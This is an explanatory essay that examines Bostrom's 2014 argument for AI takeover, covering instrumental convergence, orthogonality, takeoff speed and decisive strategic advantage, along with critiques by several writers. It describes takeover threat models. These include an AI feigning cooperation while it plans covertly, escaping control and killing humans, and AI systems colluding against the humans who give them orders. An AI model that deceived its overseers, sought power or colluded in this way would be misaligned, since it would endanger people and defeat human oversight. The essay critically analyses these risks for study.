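# Power-seeking in Bostrom's 2014 argument for AI takeover

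## What the 2014 argument claims

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the first machine to surpass human intelligence by a wide margin could end up in control of the world, and that human extinction could easily follow. His reasoning is that a machine pursuing almost any goal with great skill would usually have reason to gather resources and to remove whatever might stop it. Power-seeking is therefore a conclusion of his argument rather than an assumption, though readers often remember the book as a warning about machines that want power. How well this conclusion is supported depends a good deal on a few definitions that seem uncontroversial at first.

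### Goals and maximizers

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) used a very similar definition and excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was good at only one narrow task. It also excluded corporations and the scientific community because they lack the integration of a single intellect. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which does not imply wisdom or good sense in choosing goals.

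A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the example of a tax return. Hardly anyone values a completed tax return for its own sake, but people file because it averts trouble that would interfere with most other things they care about. Instrumental goals can therefore help predict behavior, since you can guess that a stranger will file a tax return while knowing almost nothing about what they want from life.

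The agent in the argument is an expected-utility maximizer. It scores every outcome with one utility function and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted score. For an option *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent takes the option, and U(o) is the outcome's score. Suppose a machine's utility function counts paperclips. The machine owns one factory and has two options. It can start production now and make 100 paperclips for certain, or it can first try to acquire a second factory. With probability 0.8 the attempt succeeds and the machine makes 200 paperclips, and with probability 0.2 the attempt ruins the machine and it makes none.

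EU(produce now) = 1 × 100 = 100

EU(expand first) = 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 0 = 160

The machine expands first, although its utility function contains nothing about factories. The calculation is the same if the goal is decimals of pi instead of paperclips and the machine can acquire computers instead of factories. But if the chance of success falls to 0.4, expanding scores only 80, so the machine stays with its one factory. The reason to acquire more therefore depends heavily on the odds of success and very little on the goal.

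In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) bases his formal treatment of power-seeking on agents that maximize expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption. He adds that it concerns how a rational agent chooses means and leaves the agent free to rank final outcomes in any way. Bostrom remarks that he has been assuming a superintelligence that seeks to maximize its expected utility only well into chapter 8 of his book, where he asks whether a more modest design would be safer. His official theses refer more loosely to intelligent agents.

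### Where the argument came from

The paperclip example comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, because well-meaning programmers had made a mistake in its goal system. It turned first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom already suggested in that paper that the first superintelligence might have no rivals and could thwart any attempt to interfere with its top goal. He also argued that an agent will not rationally change its own top goal, since doing so would make that goal less likely to be achieved. In 2003 he presented this second point as good news, because it meant that a machine that started out friendly would stay friendly.

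The next part of the argument comes from two 2008 papers by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. He argued that advanced AI systems of all kinds would show "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom called these papers pioneering and kept the underlying idea, but he disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns, for example, without having a drive to do so. Bostrom's 2012 paper replaced the term with two theses, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis.

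Much of the 2012 paper's conclusion reappears almost word for word in chapter 8 of the book. Bostrom wrote in the paper that a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare, and he changed this in the book to "in fact technically a lot easier". The paper ended with a warning against relying on instrumental motives to keep a superintelligence well behaved, while the book ends the same line of thought with human extinction. The book reaches this conclusion using the premise that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead over everyone else, a possibility the paper had mentioned only in passing, as a special case.

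There is some dispute about how much of this was Bostrom's own. Goertzel (2015), who builds AI systems, says in a review article also titled *Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put forward nearly all of the book's core ideas in blog posts and online essays, either before Bostrom or at the same time. Goertzel credits Bostrom with giving those ideas the detail and force of good analytic philosophy.

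### The premises of chapter 8

Chapter 8 bears the title "Is the default outcome doom?" Bostrom argues there in running prose. Set out in numbered steps, much as the philosopher John Danaher set it out in 2014, the argument goes like this:

1. The first-mover thesis. The first superintelligence may obtain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. It could then form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and shape the future of Earth-originating life.
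2. The orthogonality thesis. More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. So nobody can take it for granted that a superintelligence will care about human beings, and unless its makers take special trouble it may have some goal as bare as calculating pi.
3. The instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In many situations these include acquiring physical resources without limit and eliminating potential threats.
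4. Therefore the first superintelligence may shape the future, could easily have final goals quite unlike human ones, and would likely have instrumental reasons for open-ended resource acquisition.
5. Human beings consist of useful resources (Bostrom mentions "conveniently located atoms") and depend on many more local resources to survive and flourish.
6. Therefore the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct.

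The last line does not follow automatically, because an agent can have a reason to take something and a better reason to leave it alone. Bostrom had addressed this in 2012. He allowed that promoting human welfare might, in some circumstances, be the best way for a superintelligence to calculate decimals of pi. But he wrote that its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating with it. In the formula, the conclusion depends on whether EU(take over) is greater than EU(cooperate), and EU(take over) is low for a machine that would probably lose a conflict.

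A first-mover advantage would enable the superintelligence to harm everyone else and reduce what it stands to lose by doing so. The first-mover thesis also supports the instrumental convergence thesis, because Bostrom makes his strongest claim about unlimited resource acquisition specifically for a superintelligent singleton. He concedes that agents without easy means of expansion, or with equally strong competitors, may often not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources. Rejecting the first-mover thesis therefore weakens more than one part of the argument.

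The list omits some of the assumptions the argument needs. One is that the AI is a maximizer. Another is that its final goals don't change. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher observed that Bostrom seemed to assume "stable and overwhelming" goals, even though Bostrom also describes cases where an agent would rewrite its own goals. A third assumption is that the makers fail to give the machine acceptable goals or to keep it in check. Bostrom admits to "loose ends" here and asks whether a project could stop its AI from gaining the advantage, or could shape the AI's values so that realizing them would also realize a satisfactory range of human values.

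### May, could easily, would likely

The verbs in the interim conclusion (line 4) differ in strength, and a reader who treats them as equivalent will think Bostrom made a much stronger claim than he did.

Bostrom claims that the first superintelligence *may* shape the future. He thinks this is a serious possibility, but "may" does not imply any minimum probability.

*Could easily* is harder to pin down, and the orthogonality thesis does not establish it, because the thesis concerns only what is possible in principle. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom explains that the thesis makes nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal logically possible, but does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. To get from "in principle" to "easily", he needs the further claim that simple, inhuman goals are easier to build in than humane ones. This is a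 claim about engineering, and in both texts he asserts it in a sentence or so. Goertzel disputes this step, pointing out that thermodynamics also permits a human head to reassemble itself in principle as a three-headed robotic chicken, which nobody worries about. He argues that the machines people actually build will grow out of particular designs and particular interactions with humans, so a survey of all possible minds may tell us little about them. His objection does not refute the orthogonality thesis, but it removes much of the support the thesis gives to Bostrom's argument.

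Bostrom's phrase *would likely* is a claim about probability, but he does not say how likely. His thesis refers to "a wide range" of final goals and situations, and Goertzel asks whether that means 90 per cent of them, 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Goertzel thinks nobody knows enough to say.

Some invented figures show how these phrases combine. Suppose the first superintelligence has a 0.3 chance of gaining a decisive advantage, a 0.5 chance of having goals alien to human interests if it gains that advantage, and a 0.8 chance of having reason to acquire resources without limit if both are true. The chance of all three is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. Other figures, equally faithful to Bostrom's words, could give 0.01 or 0.6.

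Bostrom outlines an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome". Existential catastrophe includes human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future. "Default" seems to mean what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. The conclusion is roughly like an engineer's finding that a bridge design could plausibly collapse, which is enough to withhold approval until somebody has checked the design, but not to estimate how many such bridges will fall. If the harm would be the end of humanity, even a modest probability justifies a good deal of checking.

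Goertzel complains that the book exploits the difference between a plausible outcome and a likely one. The title of chapter 8 suggests that doom is likely, but the chapter really answers whether doom is plausible. This seems fair as a criticism of tone, but it doesn't affect the premises, because Bostrom words the argument itself carefully. Quoting chapter 8 as proof that superintelligence will probably kill everyone goes beyond the text.

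### Which steps need evidence

The link between maximizing a goal and seeking resources is largely a priori, meaning that reasoning can establish it without observation. In the same way, anyone who understands raffles can work out that two tickets give a better chance than one without watching a draw. Bostrom reports no experiment. He considers what it is to be an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility, and concludes that such an agent will seek extra resources if they would help its goal more than the effort of getting them would hinder it. A machine that passed up useful, easily obtained resources would not refute this, because it would either not be such an agent or have a goal that those resources did not serve.

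The claim that resources serve *almost any* goal rests partly on physics. Bostrom argues that mature technology could turn matter, space and free energy to nearly any purpose. This is very plausible, but it is a fact about our universe and what technology can do in it, and it doesn't follow from the concept of an agent.

The first-mover thesis is empirical. It depends on how quickly takeoff goes (the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence) and on what everyone else is doing in the meantime. The claim that anyone will build a superintelligence that is a maximizer is also empirical. Tarsney thinks it is debatable whether a sufficiently capable AI system *must* be an agent with goals in the outside world. He does expect developers to choose to build such systems, because software that carries out complex plans on its own can replace human workers and so has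 enormous economic value. His forecast is about what people will pay for, and it does not extend to whether the resulting agents will maximize expected utility.

This division explains why people argue past each other about the book. A critic points to a well-behaved AI system, and a defender answers that the argument was never about that system. Both can be right, because the a priori part describes what a maximizer would do but not how many maximizers there will be. Observations of present systems are evidence about how many there will be, but the evidence is imperfect because Bostrom argues that a machine with bad goals would have reason to behave well while it was weak.

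### Where power comes in

Power, in the broad sense, is the ability to influence outcomes. Power-seeking is choosing actions because they increase or protect one's own power. Bostrom's argument is now the standard source for the idea that AI systems might seek power, but Tarsney notes that the concept plays little explicit role in Omohundro's 2008 work or Bostrom's 2012 paper. Bostrom lists more specific things in that paper, such as survival and resources. He writes in its closing sentence that superintelligences might turn their intelligence into extreme power and influence, but he offers no thesis about power itself.

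Later writers grouped the instrumental goals Bostrom lists under the single heading of power-seeking. Tarsney gives the reason: an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while it exists and none once it is destroyed, and resources, information and better thinking all plainly increase what it can do. Joseph Carlsmith has since gone further and made power-seeking a separate premise. In Bostrom's argument, it follows when an agent maximizes a final goal in a world where controlling more things raises its score, as the second factory did in the paperclip example.

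Bostrom's argument does not require a machine to have an urge to dominate. This answers the common reply that a machine would lack such an urge because it did not evolve among rivals and has no status to defend. Bostrom agrees that the urge may be absent, and in 2003 he had already found nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wished only to serve humanity and had no desire to "liberate" itself. Goertzel still suspects anthropomorphism, and compares the convergence thesis to a dog's belief that every future super-dog will live for meat, sex and running around in fields. The comparison fails because Bostrom derived his list of convergent goals by asking what helps a maximizer, not by looking at human desires. Goertzel's better objection is that Bostrom presents the dangers of one AI design, the maximizer, as dangers of AI in general.

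In Bostrom's 2014 argument, a system seeks power because power helps it maximize its goal. If a system does not maximize, or if its goal gives it nothing to gain from wider control, the argument gives no other reason to expect it to seek power.

### Two other reconstructions

Because Bostrom never numbers his premises, other readers have divided the argument differently. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), the philosopher Gregor Betz mapped its claims and supporting arguments. His map has the same final thesis as the book, that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, and adds a supporting argument that superintelligence is a serious possibility within this century. Betz replaces the first-mover thesis with a premise named "Superpower", that a seed superintelligence (one at the start of its self-improvement) has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth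 under its control, including human beings. He drops the book's "may" from this claim and extends the convergence thesis to all superintelligent systems "no matter what their final goals", where Bostrom wrote of a wide range. On Betz's map, these premises would make a takeover likely. They are also easier to attack, because a single superintelligence with a modest goal and no interest in further resources would be a counterexample to his version of the convergence thesis.

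*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lays out the argument in four premises. Superintelligence is likely to arrive within decades to centuries. Some superintelligent agent is then likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That agent would likely capture all or most of the cosmic endowment, which is the space and resources of the accessible universe. It would likely use them in ways that clash with human values. The catastrophe is this use of the universe, so the conclusion does not require anyone to die. Bostrom infers resource acquisition from the convergence thesis, whereas the post takes as a premise that it will likely happen. The post also qualifies every other premise with "likely". Each step presupposes the one before, so the probabilities multiply, and four steps at 0.8 give about 0.41. Even on fairly generous figures, the post's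 summary that the whole scenario is likely does not follow from its premises.

The post also argues that Bostrom changes the meaning of "intelligence" between premises. His claim about rapid self-improvement requires intelligence to be a single quantity that can grow. His claim that a machine could overpower humanity requires it to include competence at practically everything humans can do. His orthogonality claim requires only skill at prediction and planning. The post objects that if intelligence includes everything humans can do, it includes pondering moral dilemmas and questioning one's own aims, and a mind good at those would be unlikely to keep believing that only paperclips mattered. A commenter on the post replied that people with a deep grasp of literature and a talent for moral philosophy have still wanted terrible things.

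The reply seems to me-free observers of either camp a fair one as far as it goes.

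## How the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage

The objection that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity bears mostly on his first-mover thesis, because chapter 4 of his book describes the growth of machine intelligence with an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. It can come from programmers, new investors or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into improvement. Neither has a unit of measurement. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, defends Bostrom on this point. It argues that Bostrom's treatment of intelligence as a number one could do calculus with is only a toy model.

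The toy model is still worth working through, because self-improvement does not automatically produce an explosion in it. Suppose a fixed team of programmers supplies constant effort and recalcitrance stays the same. Intelligence then rises by the same amount every month. Now let the system do its own research, so that optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence, I:

dI/dt = cI / R

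Here c is a constant and R is the recalcitrance. If R stays the same, I grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals. If R falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before. But if R rises in proportion to I, because every improvement makes the next one harder to find, the system again gains a fixed amount per month, even though it does all the work itself.

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People could pass laws and set up institutions during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one.

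### The case for a quick takeoff

Bostrom expects recalcitrance to hold steady or fall once machines reach roughly human level. Perhaps only one insight is missing, and the system will leap ahead when somebody finds it. A project could also buy much more hardware, or let a machine that reads quickly absorb the whole internet. Meanwhile, optimization power should rise, at first because success attracts money and researchers, and later because the system passes what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself.

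Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book in 2014, reconstructed this argument in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6*. She did not think it held, but said she might not be doing it justice. The step she found most controversial was that rapid progress before crossover must either become explosive by itself or bring crossover close.

Grace used Google to illustrate how far away crossover can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. Its own staff also search the web, but if searching takes up 0.5 per cent of their working hours, they save only 0.05 per cent of their time. The next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Strong feedback would require Google's products to provide most of what its employees need in order to work. Grace found that hard to imagine for Google and harder for other projects.

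She also looked for evidence that a surge of interest speeds up research. Government funding for renewable energy in the OECD countries rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, yet the rate of technical progress changed surprisingly little on the measures she found, some of which were almost straight lines. This single example, from a field that has to build physical equipment, is weak evidence about software, but it does count against assuming that more funding will speed up progress.

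Participants in the reading group also doubted the sudden gains from hardware and reading. They pointed out that a machine would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and that its makers would already have bought the hardware if it was cheap and useful. Language models have since developed in roughly this way, with their makers training them on enormous amounts of internet text from the start. The case for a quick takeoff therefore depends mostly on the growth of optimization power.

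### How a lag becomes a lead

A quick takeoff wouldn't put one project in charge if all the leading projects took off together, so Bostrom's argument also depends on how far the first project is ahead of the second. Grace's notes on his next chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), report that in the historical cases Bostrom considers, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest rivals. With a lead of that size, a project would probably complete a week-long takeoff before any rival began, but the lead would hardly matter in a takeoff lasting fifty years.

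An illustration with invented numbers makes the connection clearer. Two projects follow the same growth curve, 120 days apart, and capability on that curve doubles every *d* days. The leader is always 120/*d* doublings ahead, so:

Leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(120/d)

| Doubling time in days (*d*) | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 365 | 1.26 |
| 120 | 2 |
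| 30 | 16 |
| 7 | about 145,000 |

The follower is as fast and competent in the last row as in the first. It will reach the leader's current level in 120 days, but by then the leader will have gone through another seventeen doublings. This is why Bostrom thinks the leader could gain a decisive advantage even if the follower begins its takeoff before the leader has finished.

The gap narrows as ideas spread between projects, and a government may narrow it by regulating the leader or taking over its winnings. But a project that is far enough ahead may find it easier to stay there. Bostrom also argues that even a rival that watched the leader closely might need months to change its approach. One participant in Grace's group found this puzzling, because a government with good enough access could copy the code and run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own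 technology would not catch up, and that the code might suit only the leader's hardware.

### From advantage to singleton

A decisive strategic advantage is an ability that its holder may choose not to use. A singleton exists only if someone uses such an advantage, or if the world reaches the same result by another route. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton characteristically can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

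The term "singleton" covers more than a machine dictatorship. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and was otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. The 2014 argument depends on a technological route to a singleton, in which an agency with a decisive lead uses its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. If its surveillance and control are good enough, nobody may ever dislodge it.

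In the same paper, Bostrom judged it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton. This judgment includes singletons that arise without an AI takeover, through treaties, shared values or centuries of political integration, so it is not an estimate of how likely the first-mover thesis is to be true.

Chapter 6 of the book describes how a machine might gain a decisive advantage. As Grace summarizes it in *Superintelligence 8*, the scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a seed AI, which gradually becomes useful for improving itself. Second, it becomes the main force behind its own improvement and undergoes an intelligence explosion. Third, it prepares covertly, working out a robust long-term plan while pretending to be cooperative, and escapes human control if necessary. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing the humans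 to remove opposition.

Bostrom thinks a system could begin with a narrow set of skills, because if it were very good at AI research, it could give itself the rest. He lists six "superpowers" that would help it take control, including strategic planning, hacking, social manipulation and technological research. He counts a skill as a superpower only if the system substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization at it.

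The first two phases concern only capability, while the last two assume that the machine already has a goal that controlling the world would serve. The scenario therefore isn't independent evidence that a superintelligence would want control. It also includes little about the difference between a project's advantage and its machine's advantage. Bostrom distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it, and Grace adds that neither group necessarily makes the decisions for the AI that emerges. If the developers remain in charge, the outcome could be a human singleton, which may also be frightening but is a different danger from AI takeover.

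### Why a ratio is not yet an ability to dominate

The table compares the leader with one follower, but a decisive strategic advantage requires superiority over everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a guest section to *Superintelligence 7*, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the discussion, he added that even then the team would have a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

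Even if the leader's capability ratio translated directly into productivity, a doubling time of 30 days would let the billion-dollar project do only the work of a 16-billion-dollar one. It would reach Christiano's figure only if the doubling time fell to about nine days. The lead would therefore matter mainly in the fastest scenarios, unless the project could gain power without matching the world's output.

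Several participants thought there were such routes. A project might need superiority only in some crucial area, or might steal resources faster than it could earn them. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which also takes large investments in equipment and people. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. He granted that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

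The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru came up as a counterexample, since a few hundred men with better technology brought down empires of millions. But the Spanish also had many local allies and carried diseases to which the population had no immunity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, answered years later that an AI might have allies too. It could advise one side in a human war and be in charge when the war ended. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines an army of robots facing an army of humans. But the conquests still show that the technological gap between two sides does not determine the outcome, because much depended on local politics and disease.

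Another difficulty is that a capable technology may not act as one party. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI system could together surpass humanity while different companies, governments and individuals controlled them. She calls this the usual outcome of technological development. The copies' combined abilities would then be a poor guide to who could defeat whom.

Ernest Davis goes further and questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans control of the planet. Davis replies that the much larger increase that preceded it had no such effect, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. I don't think this is very reassuring, because an intellect that surpassed us at strategy and technology would differ from us in the ways that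 have mattered in human history. But Davis's objection does show that the claim that greater intelligence brings greater power needs its own argument.

### Gradual progress and many rivals

Christiano's main objection is that technologies normally spread beyond the group that invents them. A small group of inventors usually does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. It also has good reason to sell or lease its invention, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Even in wartime, when selling helps the enemy, he expects coalitions to share technology until at most a handful of factions remain. Anyone who thinks AI will give one small group control of the world therefore has to explain why AI is unusual.

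Christiano accepts that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he doesn't expect such a jump. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his proposed test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff is extremely fast by historical standards, and a takeoff that lasted a few years would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. He and Bostrom mainly disagree about whether weaker systems will already have transformed the economy, and strengthened everybody else, by the time a superintelligence arrives.

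In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could leave one project able to take over. He supposed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. Since industrialization began, he argued, a lead of about 30 years has been enough for one power to dominate the others, as if the Germany of 1939 had arrived in the world of 1910. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. A company might keep its lead by keeping its discoveries secret while still using everyone else's. Industrial Britain failed to keep its secrets, but they were spread across a whole economy and spies had decades to steal them.

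In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo later explained that he had made a serious mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). Suppose a company has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the company is a year ahead. If the rival starts gaining 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the company only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need to hoard 1,000 ideas.

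He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows, but the second stays the same number of seconds behind. If a strong wind pushes both cars equally and supplies 90 per cent of their acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind represents public research, so if a company makes only a small part of the world's progress, its lead in time will dwindle as progress accelerates.

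The table above can easily lead to the same mistake because it holds the lag at 120 days in every row. That is reasonable if each project drives its own progress and keeps the results to itself. But suppose the leader is twice as capable as the follower when *d* is 120, and shared discoveries then speed both of them up until *d* is 30. If the ratio stays at 2, the lag has fallen to 30 days. The ratio would reach 16 only if the lag stayed at 120 days.

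In his review, Kokotajlo still thought a single corporation could probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano had agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, so their remaining disagreement was mostly about companies. Kokotajlo thought a company might not have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods. He imagined that AI systems would usually have taken over the company first.

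By then he had also become more interested in a danger that doesn't require a single leader. Powerful AI systems in many places might decide it was time to defect and form a coalition against the humans giving them orders. A balance of power among AI companies would not prevent this. This argument differs from the one in chapter 8 because it requires an explanation of why the systems would cooperate with each other and not with humans.

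### Reading the signs of a lead

Much of this dispute is about quantities that people can try to measure, but none of the obvious measurements would settle it. If different companies keep taking the lead in AI models, that is some evidence that ideas, staff or money are spreading fast enough to prevent a runaway lead. But a ranking of released models leaves out the systems companies use internally, and one of those could be speeding up its maker's research. The delay before freely downloadable models match the best private ones has the same weakness. Measuring that delay in months also tells us little by itself, because, as the table shows, four months might contain a third of a doubling or seventeen doublings.

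The share of a company's research that its AI systems lead is closer to what Bostrom means by crossover, but even a large share may not make research much faster. If AI did half of a project's work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the project would run at most twice as fast. Grace mentions a similar objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks that slower processes would soon hold up faster thinking. Experiments take time to run, and chips take time to manufacture.

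A feedback loop does not sustain itself just because AI systems help to build their successors. In Bostrom's equation, the extra optimization power from each improvement has to make up for any rise in recalcitrance. Good evidence that this was happening would be important support for a fast or moderate takeoff. It would not show who benefits, because several companies could run the same loop at once, and outside research might keep their capabilities close.

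### What the advantage adds to the argument

A decisive strategic advantage gives a machine the means to take over, and it can also make takeover a better choice than cooperation. Suppose, using invented numbers again, that cooperating with humans has a utility of 10 for a machine, a successful takeover 100 and a failed one 0. Among strong rivals, its chance of success might be 0.02, so attempting a takeover has an expected utility of 2 and the machine cooperates. With a decisive advantage, its chance might be 0.95, which raises the expected utility to 95, so the machine attempts a takeover even though its final goal hasn't changed.

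This calculation underlies Bostrom's concession about agents with strong competitors. It is also consistent with Tarsney's finding that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

People have sometimes declined this kind of gamble. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1945, and it did not try to conquer the world with them. Participants in Grace's group disagreed about whether it could have succeeded. One of them, drawing on Bostrom's remarks about risk aversion, suggested that the United States would probably have refused even a 50% chance of global hegemony if the alternative was destruction. A machine that cared only about expected utility might take that gamble if it valued hegemony highly enough.

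Bostrom estimates that the resources of the accessible universe could support at least 10^58 emulated human lives, and a singleton would have no competitors for those resources. If a successful takeover were worth 100,000 in the example instead of 100, even the machine with a 0.02 chance of success would attempt it, for an expected utility of 2,000. So the first-mover thesis matters most for machines whose goals limit how much they can gain. A machine whose utility keeps rising with every additional galaxy might attempt a takeover long before it had a decisive advantage.

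## Why intelligence does not guarantee acceptable goals

Whether a machine would use a decisive advantage against people depends on its final goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can, in principle, be combined with "more or less any final goal". If the thesis is right, people can't count on a machine's intelligence to keep it from taking over the world.

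Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On that definition, the orthogonality thesis is close to obvious for an expected-utility maximizer. All its skill goes into estimating probabilities and finding good options. Its goal is set only by its utility function, which a programmer could replace without changing the rest. For example, if you reverse the sign of the scores in a chess program, it will use the same skill to lose.

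The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In *General purpose intelligence*, Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong also excludes goals so complex that the agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was.

Armstrong uses other arguments to extend the orthogonality thesis to neural networks and human beings, because they have no separate utility function that someone could swap. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and an AI that resembled a human mind could presumably have any of them. He also argues that a critic would have to believe that some goal could never be combined with high intelligence, even if a whole society spent a million years and vast resources trying. This is hard to believe,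 but it also shows that the thesis is modest, since it is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

### Belief and motive

The main philosophical objection is that some beliefs may motivate action by themselves. Suppose that moral facts exist, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, and that nobody can fully grasp one without wanting to act on it. A superintelligence would then care about morality whatever its makers had intended. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, calls this the motivating belief objection.

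The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that a belief, even one about what it is good to do, cannot move anyone to act unless they also have some desire. Knowing that a mushroom is poisonous keeps you from eating it only if you want to live. If Hume was right, a machine designed to make paperclips could learn every moral truth without changing its goal.

Philosophers still dispute Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action, and Bostrom doesn't want the orthogonality thesis to depend on it. He suggests three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. High intelligence might not require the agent to acquire those particular beliefs. Or someone might build a system that planned effectively without anything like human beliefs and desires.

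Danaher expects a staunch moral realist, who thinks moral facts exist regardless of anyone's opinion, to reject the first suggestion and say that moral beliefs would be the overriding ones. He finds the second harder to defeat, because a machine needs true beliefs about whatever affects its plans, which may not include moral facts. He has trouble even imagining the third. He advises proceeding as if the thesis were true, because the objection is uncertain and the stakes are high. This is a sensible policy, but it doesn't make the thesis more likely to be true.

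Bostrom also separates intelligence from richer notions of rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, even though he has no false beliefs about the choice. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on this, because such a man could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

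The philosopher Sharon Street describes a woman, Hortense, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays and books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to arrange to be forced, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that she is a poor planner by Bostrom's own standards, since Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to protect its final goals from change. Good planning may therefore rule out goals that reverse every week, but it does not rule out a constant goal such as making paperclips.

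### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis establishes only that a superintelligence with an alien goal is logically possible, but Bostrom's conclusion is about machines that people might actually make. The thesis could be true even if no human team could build such a machine, or if human teams could build one but hardly any ever would.

Armstrong separately considers the agents people could build, and says his arguments make the thesis more likely for them but don't prove it. He also expects the first AIs to come from particular teams aiming at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that high intelligence will not supply good goals by itself. Armstrong, though he defends the thesis, therefore gives some support to Goertzel's complaint that we can learn little about the minds people will build by surveying possible minds.

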